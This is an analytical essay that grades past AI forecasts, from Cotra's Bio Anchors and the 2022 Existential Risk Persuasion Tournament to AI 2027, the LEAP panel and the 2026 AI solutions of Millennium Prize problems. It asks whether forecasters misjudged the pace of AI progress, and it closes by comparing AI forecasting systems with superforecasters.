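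Combining the two halves gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052.

### Why the date now looks twenty years late

According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 reassessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was right about the main driver of AI progress, which was companies building giant data centres, and her forecasts of spending and prices were fairly close. Her least accurate input was algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200%, a tripling. This comparison relies on a 2025 report by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a later model by Tom Davidson that made similar assumptions. In those data, physical computing power for training grew 3.6-fold a year and effective computing power grew 10.7-fold.

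A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from the roughly 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, and assumes constant growth. It leaves out the faster initial growth and the limits on spending and efficiency that Cotra assumes.

| Anchor | Weight | Training FLOP | Year reached at 2.4-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
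|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2050 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2067 | 2037 |

The medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, moves from 2050 to 2031. The later dates in the last column are doubtful because spending can't grow at this pace for long. Still, at the faster rate, a tenfold error in the computation required shifts the date by only one year. The growth rate of effective computing power therefore matters much more than whether the estimate of evolution's computation includes worms.

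Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the medium-horizon date to 2035. Correcting only the growth in physical computing power moves it to 2037, so that error mattered too. Cotra had not accounted for companies training their models for longer, and small errors in yearly growth rates compound over decades. But the calculation overstates the error in computing power because it ignores the rapid growth she expected before 2025.

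Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the best image classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 classifier AlexNet to match AlexNet's performance, which is a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers could optimise directly for such a narrow test but could not yet do so for transformative AI. At the study's rate, the medium-horizon date would have been 2043, so her adjustment explains about half of the 15 years she lost through algorithmic progress.

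The rest of the error comes from measuring progress on an old task. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, used chess as an example in a discussion that *Bio Anchors* reproduces. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. But 1995 software could not have reached the 2015 level even with vastly more computing power, so the software gains were far larger by that measure. Matching AlexNet's performance was likewise an old goal, but Cotra needed to know how quickly algorithms improve at the frontier. Christiano made this point by early 2022, well before the error was obvious.

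The corrected figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates of algorithmic progress by nearly a factor of ten, and that better training data may account for most of the gains. MIT FutureTech found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from growing computing power. Cotra's emphasis on computing power would then look even better, though her efficiency forecast would still be too low.

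### Partial credit for the regime

"Twenty years late" compares Cotra's date with newer forecasts, which mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten. Transformative AI in her sense hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet check how much computation it requires. Only the human lifetime anchor can already be tested. If effective computing power passed that level around 2025 without a second Industrial Revolution, Cotra was right to give that anchor only 5%.

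Cotra's forecast of when developers would have enough computing power was too late. How much credit she deserves for expecting that power to drive progress depends on how widely people doubted it in 2020, and many did, according to a recollection in Astral Codex Ten. But a government that had planned around her date of 2052 would have prepared for the wrong decades. Timing is part of forecasting a regime shift, so identifying the right driver but missing the date by about twenty years is only a partial success.

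Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, read the report more modestly in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Epoch AI similarly describes the date for training one giant model as a soft upper bound on the arrival of transformative AI, since researchers may find a more efficient way to build it. On that reading, an early arrival would not count against the report, but a bound in the 2050s fits an arrival in 2027 as well as one in 2047. Cotra also thought that her model overstated the chance of an early arrival, because regulation and other obstacles could slow things down, but she seems to have erred in the opposite direction.

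Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that the date was too late. He expected new paradigms to make AI cheaper to build, and he objected that effective computing power can't represent such changes. He read Cotra's approach as implying that 2006 methods could have matched modern deep learning with about fifty times the computing power, which he considered absurd. Most commenters on his essay disagreed. He now appears to have been right that the date was too late, but he gave few dates of his own. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions one even-odds bet on 2030, which he had not made entirely seriously.

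His reason may also have been right, depending on what counts as a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten argues that progress since 2020 still fits on the scale of effective computing power. Reasoning models are the best candidate for an exception, since they improve their answers by using more computation after training.

Forecasters who relied on base rates may have missed by more. Epoch AI compared Cotra's model with the semi-informative priors model, which estimates when AI will arrive partly from how often other ambitious research goals have succeeded. That model gives an 11% chance of transformative AI by 2050, compared with Cotra's 47%, and a median arrival date after 2100. Cotra's log score will be better by ln(0.47/0.11), or 1.45, if transformative AI arrives by 2050, and worse by ln(0.89/0.53), or 0.52, if it doesn't. A forecast based only on past frequencies leaves out computing power,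 the slow driver, so it would barely have changed as computing power grew.

### The 2022 tournament

Unlike Cotra's forecast, which is one person's view of one question, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people on many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, asking about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded participants for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

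By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. Progress was faster than either group expected in all four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
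| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the forecasters had made a separate mistake on each test, they would probably have guessed too high on some and too low on others. All four misses were in the same direction, which suggests that the forecasters misjudged the pace of the whole field. The experts were less wrong, but they deserve limited credit for this because the four results seem to be related. If the scores on these questions have a correlation of 0.5, the four questions provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones.

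The results on climate technology make the experts' advantage look weaker still. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may simply have been optimistic about the technology they worked on.

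Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, well within chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and none that it beat the trend.

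The institute attributes the success of these rules partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The average could therefore hide a serious failure on the few questions where a field sped up, just as the overall parity between the groups hides the AI and climate results.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-term warnings to trust. It compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. A modest link could still exist, because thirty-eight questions measure one person's skill imprecisely, and that noise pulls any correlation towards zero. For now, though, the results don't support the claim that the better forecasters have settled the question of AI risk.

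A second set of outcomes is due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The tournament's participants were too cautious about AI, but Daniel Kokotajlo became known for the accuracy of an earlier forecast. In August 2021 Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario AI 2027, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI's next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", then lists some exceptions. The table shows grades for eight of his claims, four about the general state of the field or society and four about specific events or numbers.

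| Claim | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| By 2025, developers focus less on bigger models and more on letting models work longer before answering | General | Right |
| Useful AI assistants that can act on their own arrive by 2026 | General | Right |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 as many new factories open | General | Wrong |
| AI propaganda surges, and by 2026 political camps use separate technology | General | Mostly wrong |
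| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Specific | Close |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | Specific | Happened in late 2022 |
| AI beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Specific | Happened in late 2022 |
| A popular post on the forum LessWrong turns out to be mostly AI-written in 2025 | Specific | Apparently did not happen |

Two of the four general claims were right. Of the four specific claims, one was close, two named the right event but the wrong year, and one seems to have failed. Eight hand-picked claims can't measure either skill, but they don't support the idea that Kokotajlo got the regime right and missed only the details. His number for the largest training run was one of his best forecasts.

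A fuller grading, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), counted 19 of the 35 claims for 2022 to 2024 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. The evaluator's impression was that technical claims did better than claims about society. The share of fully right claims fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The evaluator spent about an hour on the grades and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough.

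Kokotajlo's account of his method fits the division between his forecasts about technology and those about society. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had started with the technology available in 2021 and kept asking what the obvious next step would be. For example, a model that predicts text can be trained to hold a conversation. A chatbot can then be trained to write notes to itself before it answers, and several such systems can check one another's work. Each step depends on the one before it, which limits the order in which they can happen. Propaganda had no such sequence, because it depended on what governments, parties and technology companies chose to do. Kokotajlo suggests that he got propaganda wrong partly because he had expected companies to keep using moderation to influence public debate, and many stopped.

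He was also right about assistants, but partly wrong about how developers would create them. He had expected developers to train language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research instead. He also underestimated how quickly the public would take up AI. For 2024 he described fading hype and slowing growth in chatbot users, and for 2026 he expected hundreds of millions of regular users. There are already more than a billion.

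Kokotajlo says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can check his calibration to separate luck from skill. His success is also not fully independent of Cotra's, because he had been reading her work in 2021 and extended the same trend in model size. Model size was the slow driver behind both forecasts, and its continued growth made both forecasters look perceptive.

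### The misses that people forget

Readers know Kokotajlo's essay today because its forecasts did well. An equally careful essay predicting an AI winter would not be getting the same attention. An earlier forecast that used Cotra's method failed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the growth of computing power with the needs of a human brain and predicted artificial general intelligence by 2010, and that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

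Yudkowsky attributes Moravec's error to estimating when a computer could run a brain-sized program without counting the computation needed to train it. Moravec and Cotra both based their forecasts on growing computing power, but his date was too early and hers now looks too late. Forecasters who expect computing power to drive AI progress can therefore still miss the date by decades in either direction.

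AI researchers have also given some dates in surveys that proved too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded 32 milestones from one survey and found that AI could not yet handle phone banking as well as a person, although the median respondent had expected it to do so by 2022. The grader admits that it is hard to say exactly when AI first achieves something.

When forecasts cover many dates, some will look impressive by chance. Suppose thirty people each pick a year at random from the same sixty-year period, and the event happens near the middle of it. Each person has about a 7% chance of being within two years of the correct date, but there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will be. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both predicted artificial general intelligence for the late 2020s. If it arrives then, their forecasts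 will be impressive, but people will have selected them from many forecasts, including Moravec's.

One remedy is to collect forecasts regardless of how they turned out. The research group AI Impacts built such a dataset, and Matthew Barnett used it to test "Platt's law", the joke that experts always put strong AI thirty years away. After he removed predictions for dates beyond 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Cotra's median was 32 years ahead. A forecast close to the usual 25 years could come from careful modelling or from a habit of the field, and readers can't tell which from the date alone. "About 25 years from now" is therefore a useful baseline for any long AI timeline.

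Kokotajlo accepts that some people expected artificial general intelligence too early, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others at OpenAI and Anthropic who thought it would have arrived by now. But he considers them a clear minority compared with the many who dismissed the idea as science fiction for years. Earlier in the same interview, when discussing economists' doubts about explosive growth, Collier had pointed out that at almost any moment in history, it was correct to predict that no Industrial Revolution was about to happen.

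Kokotajlo and Collier can both be right, because Kokotajlo counts people who were wrong about the present decade, while Collier counts all the decades in which expecting no change was right. People who dismissed artificial general intelligence in 1988 were right to doubt Moravec's forecast for 2010, even if they failed to foresee what came after.

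## AI forecasts made one or two years ahead

Forecasts made one or two years ahead are easier to grade than Moravec's or Cotra's because most include numbers and many of their deadlines have passed. We can treat forecasts of a quantity that combines many tasks or customers as tests of regime forecasting, and forecasts of a single decision or result as tests of event forecasting. Some questions fit neither category well.

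### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked people to forecast AI developments in 2025. According to its *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI reports that most of them came through the site's newsletter and X posts. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

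The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Two starting scores appear where OpenAI's December announcement of its o3 model raised the best known score while the survey was open.

| Question | Kind | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Regime indicator | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
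| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Regime indicator | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Regime indicator | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Regime indicator | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Regime indicator | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Regime indicator | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
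| Americans who call technology the top problem | Regime indicator | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level | Event | – | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level | Event | – | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Event | – | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level | Event | – | 40% | Void |

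On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the best scores known after o3 would have missed by 30. That baseline is easy to beat, but forecasters had little else to extrapolate from on FrontierMath, because it was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3. Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, so they do not seem to have misjudged the overall pace of progress, as the 2022 tournament's participants did.

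The survey caused part of the Cybench error. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the organisers told respondents the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was a rise of 1.1 in log-odds. The same rise from 45% would give 71%, so the outdated figure accounts for about nine of the 20 percentage points by which the forecast was too low.

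The revenue forecast has a similar problem. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an August figure for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure and reduced the error by two fifths. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold, which few people had expected even in a group so confident about AI.

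It is debatable whether a benchmark score is a regime indicator, because it averages over many tasks but a single release can move it a long way. OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath score by 22 points in a day, so people who answered before the announcement were forecasting from a lower score than people who answered after it. Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors, finished third in the survey. She answered about a week before the announcement and reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

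The questions about risk levels are clearer cases of events, because each depended on one company's decision. On the three that OpenAI's decisions settled, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but they do show how much an event forecast can depend on matters other than AI's abilities. Some respondents thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk, and the persuasion question became void in April 2025 when the company dropped that category.

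The weapons question could also resolve "yes" in two ways. A model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or it could give useful help to anyone with basic training. Many respondents argued that a truly new threat was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the respondents underestimated how much models would help beginners, which was enough for a "high" rating.

The forecasters' accuracy over the year did not show whose view of the next decade was better. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster benchmark gains than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone can also expect rapid benchmark gains and still doubt that they will soon transform the economy, and one year of scores doesn't show whether that doubt is justified.

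For 2026, Cotra forecast trends and single tasks separately. Her median for the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of the year was 169, almost exactly on the current trend line. Her median for the three companies' combined revenue rate was $110 billion. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached a combined $100 billion by July.

She also named five tasks that AI would probably master in 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. For example, she expected AI to play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that Anthropic's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours, roughly what a child would need. She also expected that AI wouldn't write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and that forecast now looks wrong. At 80% confidence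 she should expect about two misses in ten, so one miss is weak evidence about her calibration.

### AI 2027 and its pace multiplier

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, two of them graded its claims about 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They expressed each numerical result as a multiple of the scenario's pace, so 0.5 means that the world moved half as fast as the scenario. For example, the scenario had AI companies reaching a value of $500 billion two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value after six months, about a third of the scenario's pace.

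Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was 75%, and in October Todd gave a range of 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's qualitative claims to be on track. Assistants that could book a trip or order food appeared in mid-2025 but struggled to find many users, while coding agents caught on quickly among programmers. The prediction that people would give these agents instructions through office chat programs was less accurate. Most of these claims are about the regime, but Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and a phrase such as "struggle to get widespread usage" is vague enough to give a grader a lot of discretion.

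The single percentage combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted rise was from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. The percentage also depends on how the graders combine the results. Grouping predictions by category first gives 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction once gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the grouped figure. Grouping prevents a topic with many related predictions from dominating the result.

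Some of the estimates used to score the forecasts also changed. The graph of coding time horizons published with AI 2027 contained an error, and progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the model behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored AI's speed-up of AI research as behind schedule too, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was when the scenario began.

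A pace multiplier converts easily into a date. In AI 2027, the leap to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjust such dates because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow. In February, they put the adjusted range at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

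The conversion also assumes that the scenario gets the order of events right and only their speed wrong. The graded claims all concern 2025, before AI was supposed to do most of the research. They test only the lead-up to the regime shift, and the score could have been 65% even if the shift never happened. A figure below 100% also doesn't show that the authors were too optimistic overall. Todd points out that AI 2027 described what they considered the single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecast.

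### The expert panel LEAP and Todd's comparison

The largest continuing record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes monthly rounds of new questions answered by 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7% of US electricity, about seven times the level when they answered, and assist in 18% of work hours, about four times the level then. Both measures are good regime indicators, but the forecasts can't be graded for years.

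LEAP has also asked about the regime directly, using scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human programmer and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, though a reader objected that the summary misstated what the question had measured. The rapid scenario would also be hard to score, because judges could reasonably disagree about whether it had arrived if AI did all the research and programming but wrote mediocre novels.

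Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, compared its shorter-term forecasts, including his own, with results available by October 2026. The table lists four of these forecasts, all for the end of 2026.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
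| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All four are regime indicators, and all four forecasts were too low. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though not by much. Advances they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Cautious forecasters did well on the wider economy. Most people expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

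This ranking comes from one period of fast progress, when anyone who leaned towards high numbers would have looked accurate. It also varies across questions. In LEAP's April and May 2026 round, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts.

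Both dates look late compared with a simple extrapolation. The best measured length was 1.5 hours when that round opened. If that length doubled every 131 days, the recent rate for METR's better-known measure at 50% success, it would pass eight hours in March 2027. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 also look low. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, but METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the round closed.

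### The Millennium Prize problems

The most striking miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. Todd reports that their median estimate was about 2054.

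Other forecasters were less pessimistic but still expected a long wait. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2040. For 2030, the experts and superforecasters both had a median of about 20%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). Their median date for an AI to solve one on its own and have the proof published was December 2035.

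The superforecaster Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute how he had approached LEAP's question. One solution since 2000 suggests a rate of one every 25 years, which gives an 18% chance over five years. Mayland rejected that rate because most of the problems are much older than the prize. He estimated that the problems were about a century old on average, and one had been solved. That is one solution in roughly 700 problem-years, which gives only a 4% chance that any of the six remaining problems will be solved within five years. Neither figure accounts for AI.

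Mayland nevertheless gave a 40% probability for 2030, twice the panel's median. He was influenced most by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Press reports later suggested that Hassabis meant the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down.

By mid-2026, there were many signs that AI was getting better at research mathematics. In June, the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions basically right on a test designed by mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in July an AI settled another problem that had stood for generations. That summer, leading human and AI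 forecasters still put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem during 2026 at 5%, according to Astral Codex Ten.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 of them worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Several mathematicians coordinated the work but did not contribute subject expertise. In October the company announced a solution to another problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) reports that a panel led by the Nobel laureate David Gross is now examining the 1,147-page solution.

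The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, after Alpöge had worked with Claude for about six weeks. Alpöge supplied the first strategy, and Claude later found several crucial steps. ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which checks proofs, and several independent mathematicians confirmed the result.

### A missed event or a missed regime?

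The longer forecasts underestimated AI's general progress in research mathematics, as well as missing the specific event. Forecasters who missed only the event would have expected AI to become good at research mathematics, but been surprised that its early successes included a Millennium problem. Todd, who was more hopeful than most of the LEAP panel, expected models to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and they reached 94% more than three years early. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. A researcher who answered 2054 was therefore wrong by decades about AI's general ability in mathematics, as well as about a particular prize problem.

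The usual pattern was partly reversed, because the particular problem was easier to foresee than the timing. Mathematicians had been getting closer to solving Navier–Stokes for years. "Everyone agreed that this would be the next one that got solved," the Fields medallist Martin Hairer said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Hassabis's remark was right about the timing, mid-2026, and, if the press reports were accurate, about the problem, but it was wrong about the company.

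In one snapshot taken before the proofs, the median of 225 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* was 40%. They therefore thought people would probably solve the next problem first, which was a reasonable view of a problem that people were close to solving. Their doubts about AI were not only about timing, since the question had no deadline.

The 5% forecast from the summer of 2026 is harder to classify, because it could have come from very different beliefs. One forecaster might have given a 25% chance that AI would solve many long-standing problems that autumn, and a 20% chance that a Millennium problem would be among them if it did. Another might have given 90% and about 5.6%. Both pairs multiply to 5%, and both forecasters get a log score of −3.0. But the regime forecast accounts for 1.4 points of the first forecaster's loss and only 0.1 of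 the second's. Nobody seems to have asked for the two probabilities separately, so we can't tell from the record which mistake people made.

The wording of the questions confuses matters further, because forecasters could score well on a question about AI and mathematics by reading the prize rules carefully. LEAP's question requires the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, and the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland noticed this and put the chance for 2027 at 2%, expecting the rule to help his Brier score, as it probably will. Todd calls his own forecast of 7% by December 2027 "woefully off", but under LEAP's wording the answer for that year will almost certainly be "no". Even 2030 is uncertain, because if a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in 2027, the institute can't recognise it before 2029,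 and for Perelman's proof the gap was seven years.

### One large mistake or the wrong method

Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for why skilled forecasters have underestimated AI year after year. One is that they made a single mistake, as good forecasters sometimes do. AI's abilities rise together, so someone who misjudges the general pace will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue for the same reason. As the formula for correlated questions showed, a long list of such misses may count as only one or two independent ones. On this view, their next forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low.

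The other explanation is that superforecasters' method doesn't suit AI. They usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances. This works for elections and wars, but it may fail where a gradual change, such as growth in computing power, keeps pushing a quantity beyond its past range, and where a forecaster does better by trusting a big idea such as scaling laws. If so, forecasters will keep erring in the same direction until they change their method.

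A run of misses gives some support to the second explanation, but how much depends on how many independent tests the run contains. If each year's forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, all five years' forecasts from 2022 to 2026 would be too low only about 3% of the time. But the years aren't independent, because the acceleration of 2024 made forecasts from 2022 and 2023 too low as well as later ones. If the five years amount to two separate tests, the chance rises to 25%.

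Forecasters have not always erred in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. This counts against the idea that careful forecasters are bound to underestimate AI.

Recent forecasts are a better test than old ones. The people who answered LEAP in the spring of 2026 knew about the acceleration and had raised their estimates of AI's impact since the previous summer, so if their earlier error was a single mistake, they should have corrected it by then. But by 8 May AI was already within half an hour of the task length they forecast for the end of the year, and in October Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours was on track. If he is right, they guessed too low again. That would favour the second explanation, though a single fast-moving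 measure is weak evidence and another burst of progress may have surprised them.

It would also help if organisers recorded in advance what a base rate and the existing trend each imply for every new question, and later scored both. The AI Digest survey gives a rough idea of how well extending trends works. Many respondents extended trends on benchmarks, and their errors were modest and went in both directions. Many also extended a trend on revenue, assuming growth of two- to threefold a year, but their forecasts were still far too low, because extrapolation doesn't help much when the growth rate itself rises.

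A two-year slowdown in AI progress would provide the most informative evidence. If forecasters who use base rates did well while trend followers overshot, their low forecasts since 2022 would look like one large mistake. If the base-rate forecasters still guessed too low, or overshot as badly as everyone else, there would be strong reason to doubt their method.

For now, the second explanation seems somewhat stronger for AI's abilities and revenue, where a measurable driver has been growing quickly. It doesn't seem to hold for society's response. Cautious forecasters were right about employment and output, and the AI Digest respondents expected public concern about technology to rise to 2%, but it reached only 0.6%.

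### AI systems as forecasters

AI has become good at forecasting, at least on ordinary questions such as whether a price will rise or a law will pass. In July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that draws questions from public data series and prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, had also passed the superforecasters' median on market questions.

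AIs have also done well in forecasting tournaments. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, notes that the gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Although the two teams nearly tied, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

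One weakness of the comparison with superforecasters is that the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute acknowledges that its adjustment grows less reliable over time.

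A more serious doubt for AI questions is that the systems may be copying market prices. In an earlier test that Good Judgment cites, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of the 527 entrants on ForecastBench did worse than the market prices they were given, and that none demonstrably did better. Copying a good market is sensible for most questions, but crowd forecasts of AI progress have been too slow, and a system that copies them will be too slow as well.

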